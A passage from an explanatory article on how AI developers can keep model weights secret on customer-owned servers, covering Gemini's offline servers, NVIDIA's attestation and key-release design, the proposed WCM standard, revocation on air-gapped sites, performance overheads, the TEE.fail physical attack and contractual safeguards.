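These claims come from the company that sells the servers. Google's announcement doesn't mention the memory or the marker. NVIDIA mostly promises to protect the customer's data. According to IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026), NVIDIA says that prompts and fine-tuning data stay encrypted, and that unauthorised people, including whoever operates the hardware, can't see or change them. Kumar made a similar promise in an earlier NVIDIA article, *NVIDIA and Google Partnership Gains Momentum*.

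Driggers didn't explain how a disconnected server gets its model back after a power cut. He said the server has to connect to Google to load a new version. If a restart also required this, an offline customer would need a connection or a replacement server after every power cut. Perhaps the server stores an encrypted copy and only the readable weights disappear. In that case the model is still on the server, and its safety depends on who can get the key.

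The customer's administrators control the server, and its memory has to hold the readable weights while it is running. Confidential computing is meant to keep the administrators out of that memory. It applies the idea of a phone's TEE to a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and stops the server's operating system from reading it. Newer NVIDIA GPUs, the chips that run the model, also support this protection.

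### How the server gets the key

Google's announcement doesn't describe how a Gemini server obtains its key, but NVIDIA has published a design for the same problem. NVIDIA intends it for companies that want to run their best models on customers' machines without revealing the weights. The customer decides what goes into the model and where the answers go, and the model's owner sees neither.

Suppose the developer of the translation model also has a much larger model for medical documents and licenses it to a hospital. Following NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the two would proceed like this:

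1. The developer builds and signs a virtual machine image, which contains the software that runs the model. It encrypts the weights and writes a policy that states which hardware and software may have the key. It then puts the key and the policy in a key service, which can be at the hospital.
2. The hospital prepares its server and starts the virtual machine. It already has the encrypted weights but can't read them.
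3. A verifier, the program that checks the evidence, sends the virtual machine a new random number.
4. The processor and the GPU report their measurements, which are hashes of the software and settings they started with. The evidence includes the random number.
5. The verifier compares the evidence with the policy. It rejects unexpected firmware (the built-in software of a chip) or an unexpected image, security features that somebody has switched off, certificates that their issuer has revoked, and a GPU in the wrong state.
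6. If everything matches, the key service sends the key to the virtual machine over a secure channel. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and starts answering questions.

The hospital's administrators don't receive the key, so the hospital doesn't have to promise to leave the weights alone. The developer is in a much better position here than with the handheld translator.

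The hospital might run an approved virtual machine on one server and present its evidence as coming from another. A proposed standard called Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) prevents this with a temporary key pair. The virtual machine creates the pair, keeps the private key and includes the public key in its signed evidence. The key service uses that public key to encrypt the model's key. The other server can forward the evidence and receive the reply, but it can't decrypt the reply without the private key.

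### One changed measurement

As with the tiny translation model, suppose each part of the hospital's system contains one character. The processor's firmware is 1, the virtual machine image is 2 and the GPU's firmware is 3. The policy accepts only the hashes of these three values. On Monday the hospital starts the approved image. On Tuesday an administrator starts a version that has changed from 2 to 4 because it includes an extra tool that can copy memory to a disk.

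| Part | Policy accepts | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor firmware | 6b86b273 | 6b86b273 | 6b86b273 |
| Virtual machine image | d4735e3a | d4735e3a | 4b227777 |
| GPU firmware | 4e074085 | 4e074085 | 4e074085 |
| Key released? | | Yes | No |

Tuesday's evidence is genuine. The processor measured the image, the random number is new and two of the three hashes are right. The verifier rejects the evidence because the other hash isn't on the list.

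It would also refuse if the change from 2 to 4 were an urgent security fix. The developer has to approve the new measurement before the hospital can use the fixed version, and should then remove the old measurement so that nobody can go back to the vulnerable version. If the developer takes a month to approve an update, the hospital has to spend that month either running insecure software or going without translations.

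The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes the same test with WCM's software. Imran Siddique, who wrote the article, is an executive at OPAQUE, the confidential computing company behind the proposal. He first supplied the approved measurement, and the program released a key. He then supplied a different one, and the program refused because that measurement wasn't in the accepted set. The test used artificial evidence and a placeholder key, with no secure hardware or model. It shows that the policy check works as intended, but not whether a real server would keep the weights secret.

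Writing and signing its own policy wouldn't help the hospital, because the operator of WCM's key service sets in advance which manifest the service accepts.

### Permission that expires

OPAQUE released WCM in September 2026. Siddique summarized its purpose: "WCM protects the model from the customer" (quoted in Help Net Security, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, 2026).

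A WCM manifest identifies the weights, lists the approved measurements and specifies what evidence the hardware must provide. The model's builder and a custodian, which operates the key service, both sign it. The manifest can also refer to an ordinary model signature.

According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation typically checks a machine only once, at start-up, so it doesn't slow down individual requests. But a server that runs for a year without restarting would then keep a year-old approval. WCM requires the running software to renew its permission at set intervals. Software that doesn't renew in time must stop serving the model and erase its key.

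Suppose the developer sets the interval at seven days and withdraws the hospital's permission on day 3. The software keeps working until day 7, requests a renewal, doesn't get one and stops. The software has to enforce this rule itself, so the approved image must include code that stops it and erases the key. Siddique points out that a program changing its internal status to "expired" doesn't prove that the key has gone from memory. The developer also has to make sure that no readable weights remain, since a thief who has those doesn't need the key.

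WCM is still a proposal. OPAQUE released it as a developer preview, and the specification hasn't reached version 1.0. Help Net Security's report doesn't name any company that uses it to protect a commercial model, and there is no sign that the Gemini servers use it.

OPAQUE says it has run the exchange of evidence and keys on an NVIDIA H100 GPU, and on Intel and AMD servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Anyone can run the 91 checks that come with the software, and they all pass, but they use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. A licensor would still have to test the type of server it plans to use.

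### Old approvals on an offline server

A server can complete all these steps without internet access if the verifier and the key service are in the same building. NVIDIA's design allows this because it places the key service on the customer's premises. However, an offline key service receives new information only when someone brings it in.

Suppose Intel discovers in March that thieves have extracted a processor's key, and adds the processor's certificate to its revocation list. The hospital's verifier last received the list in January, so it still accepts that processor. The random number doesn't prevent this, because it only proves that the evidence is new. Similarly, if the developer withdraws approval from a faulty image, the verifier will keep accepting that image until it receives the update.

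NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a verifier that sends the GPU's evidence to an external NVIDIA service for checking. An air-gapped server can't reach that service, so its local verifier needs a copy of the expected values that somebody keeps up to date.

NVIDIA deals with part of this problem by contract. Businesses that store results from its attestation service must promptly tell their own customers when NVIDIA revokes one. That works only if the message can reach the offline site and somebody there acts on it.

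An expiry date limits the damage without any message. The developer could send the hospital a signed renewal by courier, valid for a fixed period. If it withdraws permission just after the courier arrives, the hospital can go on using the model until the renewal runs out:

| Renewal valid for | Deliveries a year | Longest use after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 52 | 7 days |
| 30 days | 12 | 30 days |
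| 90 days | 4 | 90 days |

The expiry date is only as reliable as the server's clock. Siddique writes that WCM needs a suitable time source, and a clock that the hospital's administrators can set back is not suitable. The administrators might also restore a backup of the key service from before the developer withdrew a measurement. The developer therefore has to protect the service's clock and its record of past decisions from the hospital, just as it protects the weights.

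For customers who can never connect, Cirrascale will simply replace the server. Driggers said that the old one "will be unplugged, purged," and that a new one will arrive with the new version of Gemini. Google could also end the arrangement at that point by declining to send the next server, but that wouldn't force the customer to return the old one.

Short renewal periods suit the licensor better than the customer. Driggers expects demand from banks that want to control everything themselves, and from countries where Google has no data centre. A government that buys an offline server to avoid depending on a foreign company won't like one that stops after seven days unless that company agrees to renew it. The server would also stop if the courier carrying the renewal were late. Long renewal periods avoid these problems, but then the licensor can do very little quickly. The two sides have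 to negotiate the length, because better cryptography can't remove this trade-off.

### A few per cent slower

Protecting a whole model in a server's TEE slows it down little. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on Intel processors, with and without protection. They used both Intel's SGX, which protects a single program, and its TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. They also ran the 7-billion-parameter model on a rented H100. NVIDIA later tested a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on its newer B300 GPUs.

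| Hardware | Slowdown with protection |
|---|---|
| Intel SGX, one processor | 4.8–6.2% |
| Intel TDX, one processor | 5.5–10.7% |
| Intel TDX, two processors | 12.1–23.8% |
| NVIDIA H100 | 4.4–7.5% |
| NVIDIA B300 | 1.0–7.5% |

The slowdown was larger with two processors because data passing between them needs extra encryption, and because the protected virtual machine didn't place data in the memory nearest to the processor that needed it. SGX's slowdown with two processors was far larger, at up to 230%. The 70-billion-parameter model was too big for one processor's memory, so a licensor with a model of that size would do better with GPUs.

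For small models, Chrapek and colleagues found that renting the protected GPU cost up to twice as much per token as renting a protected Intel processor when the system handled only a few short requests at a time. The costs evened out at 128 simultaneous requests. A hospital with a 7-billion-parameter translation model and a handful of users might not need a GPU.

Protected inference loses an average of 3.9% of normal performance across the 14 combinations of text length and number of users in NVIDIA's table. Only two combinations reach NVIDIA's headline figure of 98% of normal performance. The average loss is small, but the figures leave out start-up, when the server has to collect evidence, wait for the key and decrypt the weights. NVIDIA also lists the wait for the first token among its measurements, but the table gives no results for it.

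Chrapek and colleagues point out that the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory or protect the direct links between GPUs. If a large model ran on eight H100s, data moving between them would have to go through the main processor to stay protected. They write that NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both the memory and the links, although they couldn't rent one with the protection switched on. NVIDIA says its Blackwell systems support up to eight protected GPUs, which is the number in Cirrascale's server.

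### Approved software can still leak

A measurement identifies the software that started but doesn't show whether it is safe. Siddique gives the example of an approved program with a function that exports the weights, which would still pass attestation and receive the key. The developer has to check for such functions before approving the image. It also has to check for ordinary bugs because, according to NVIDIA, confidential computing doesn't protect against vulnerabilities in the application.

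The measurement may also leave out the settings that programs often read when they start, such as where to write their log files. NVIDIA warns that settings supplied by the software that manages a group of servers are untrusted and can be manipulated by an attacker, unless the customer receives them as sealed secrets. If the approved image has a setting for detailed error reports that include parts of the memory, the hospital could turn it on without changing the image's hash. The developer can prevent this by removing the option or fixing its value inside the image.

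Attestation also does not stop the hospital from asking the model millions of questions and using the answers to train a cheaper one. A licensor can watch for this pattern when it runs the model on its own servers, but not in NVIDIA's design, where it sees neither the questions nor the answers.

The licensor also has to rely on NVIDIA's assurances for much of the protection, because outsiders can't fully examine the hardware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a security study of NVIDIA's protected GPUs, reports that NVIDIA has published some of the software but that most of the system remains closed. It calls the system a major step forward and concludes that it secures most of the data but not always the information around it. In one case, messages between the processor and the GPU were encrypted, but the data that organises the message queue wasn't. This gap doesn't amount to a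 way of stealing weights.

### When the customer owns the server room

The whole procedure depends on keys inside the chips. According to Help Net Security, an attacker who extracts a chip's key can produce valid signatures that look the same as the chip's own.

SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* describes TEE.fail, an attack that researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed in October 2025. Someone with physical access to a server and equipment costing under $1,000 could use it to forge attestations, so that an unprotected machine passed for a protected one, even in NVIDIA's GPU checks.

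One forged report could lead the key service to send the model's key to a machine that doesn't protect the weights. Whoever controlled that machine could then save the weights and keep them even if the licensor later withdrew permission.

Intel and AMD published advisories, but both said that their products are not meant to resist attacks requiring physical access. NVIDIA similarly puts most physical attacks out of scope in its documentation and says that the servers should be in physically secure data centres.

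This is reasonable advice for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider, which guards the building, employs the technicians and has little reason to attack its customers. It is much less reassuring when the customer owns the building. A locked door at a hospital keeps burglars out, but the developer wants to keep the weights from the hospital itself, which has the key.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that Intel says it can't change the memory encryption of its current processors with an update. They expect physical attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future. They describe two other precautions, which several blockchain projects are now introducing. One is to check that a server is in a secure location, such as a known cloud provider's data centre. The other is to accept only particular processors known to be in safe places.

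The developer would be much better protected if its policy accepted only the processors in the 20 servers it has delivered. If the policy accepts any genuine, up-to-date processor of the right model, an attacker can buy a similar server, take it apart in private and use its key to forge a report. With the restriction, the attacker needs one of the 20 delivered servers. The hospital has one, so the restriction doesn't stop the hospital from attempting the attack.

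The newest hardware doesn't clearly change the situation. NVIDIA's Rubin generation protects a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 of NVIDIA's own Vera processors as one unit. The TEE.fail researchers attacked Intel and AMD processors, so their result doesn't directly apply to Vera, but that isn't evidence that Vera would resist a similar attack.

### What the licensor can still control

Driggers's marker is meant to make physical access less useful. Card payment terminals have a similar defence in their tamper-responsive cases, which have sensors that erase the secrets inside when somebody opens or drills into the case. It is unclear whether the Gemini server also reacts to being opened. Driggers said that it reacts to anything "against confidential compute", which could mean only a change to its software or settings.

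Even a very good case can only erase the readable weights by cutting the power. It cannot erase the GPU's signing key, which NVIDIA builds permanently into the chip. The licensor should therefore also remove the chips of any opened, missing or overdue server from its approved list. Otherwise an attacker could let one server's weights be erased, take their time extracting a chip's key, and use it to request the next version of the model.

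The licensor can also choose to keep the server in one of Cirrascale's data centres, where the customer gets a private machine but never has unsupervised physical access to it. The licensor then has to trust Cirrascale's staff instead of the staff of every bank and hospital, and Cirrascale would lose its business with Google if it gave anyone access to the chips. NVIDIA also offers a "bare-metal" version of confidential computing, in which an AI company operates and verifies dedicated machines itself. That gives the licensor control of the software, but if the machines are on the customer's premises, the customer still controls the building. Neither arrangement suits a customer that insists on having the server in its own vault.

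The licensor needs a contract with that customer. Besides granting the right to inspect, the contract could require the customer to report any shutdown caused by tampering, to let only named technicians open the server, and to return it by a fixed date. Refusing to return the server would then be a breach, even if the licensor couldn't prove that anybody had touched the weights. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* describes Gemini's licence as priced per server, which at least gives both sides a reason to keep count of the servers.

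A bank or a hospital that breaks such a contract could lose money, damage its reputation and face action from regulators, and Google can know exactly which organisation has each server. An intelligence agency may be harder to sue, and these penalties may not deter a company that is about to go bankrupt.

The number of customers also matters, because a single leak releases the model. Suppose each customer's server has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights in a year, independently of the others. With five servers, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995^5, or about 2.5%. With 50 servers, it is 22%. If the licensor reduces the risk per server to 0.1% by choosing its 50 customers more carefully, the chance falls to about 5%. Nobody has published real figures for this risk, but a licensor might reasonably turn away a customer that can pay, because each additional server makes a leak more likely.

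The licensor can also choose which model to put on the server, such as one it plans to replace within months or a copy with its own watermark.
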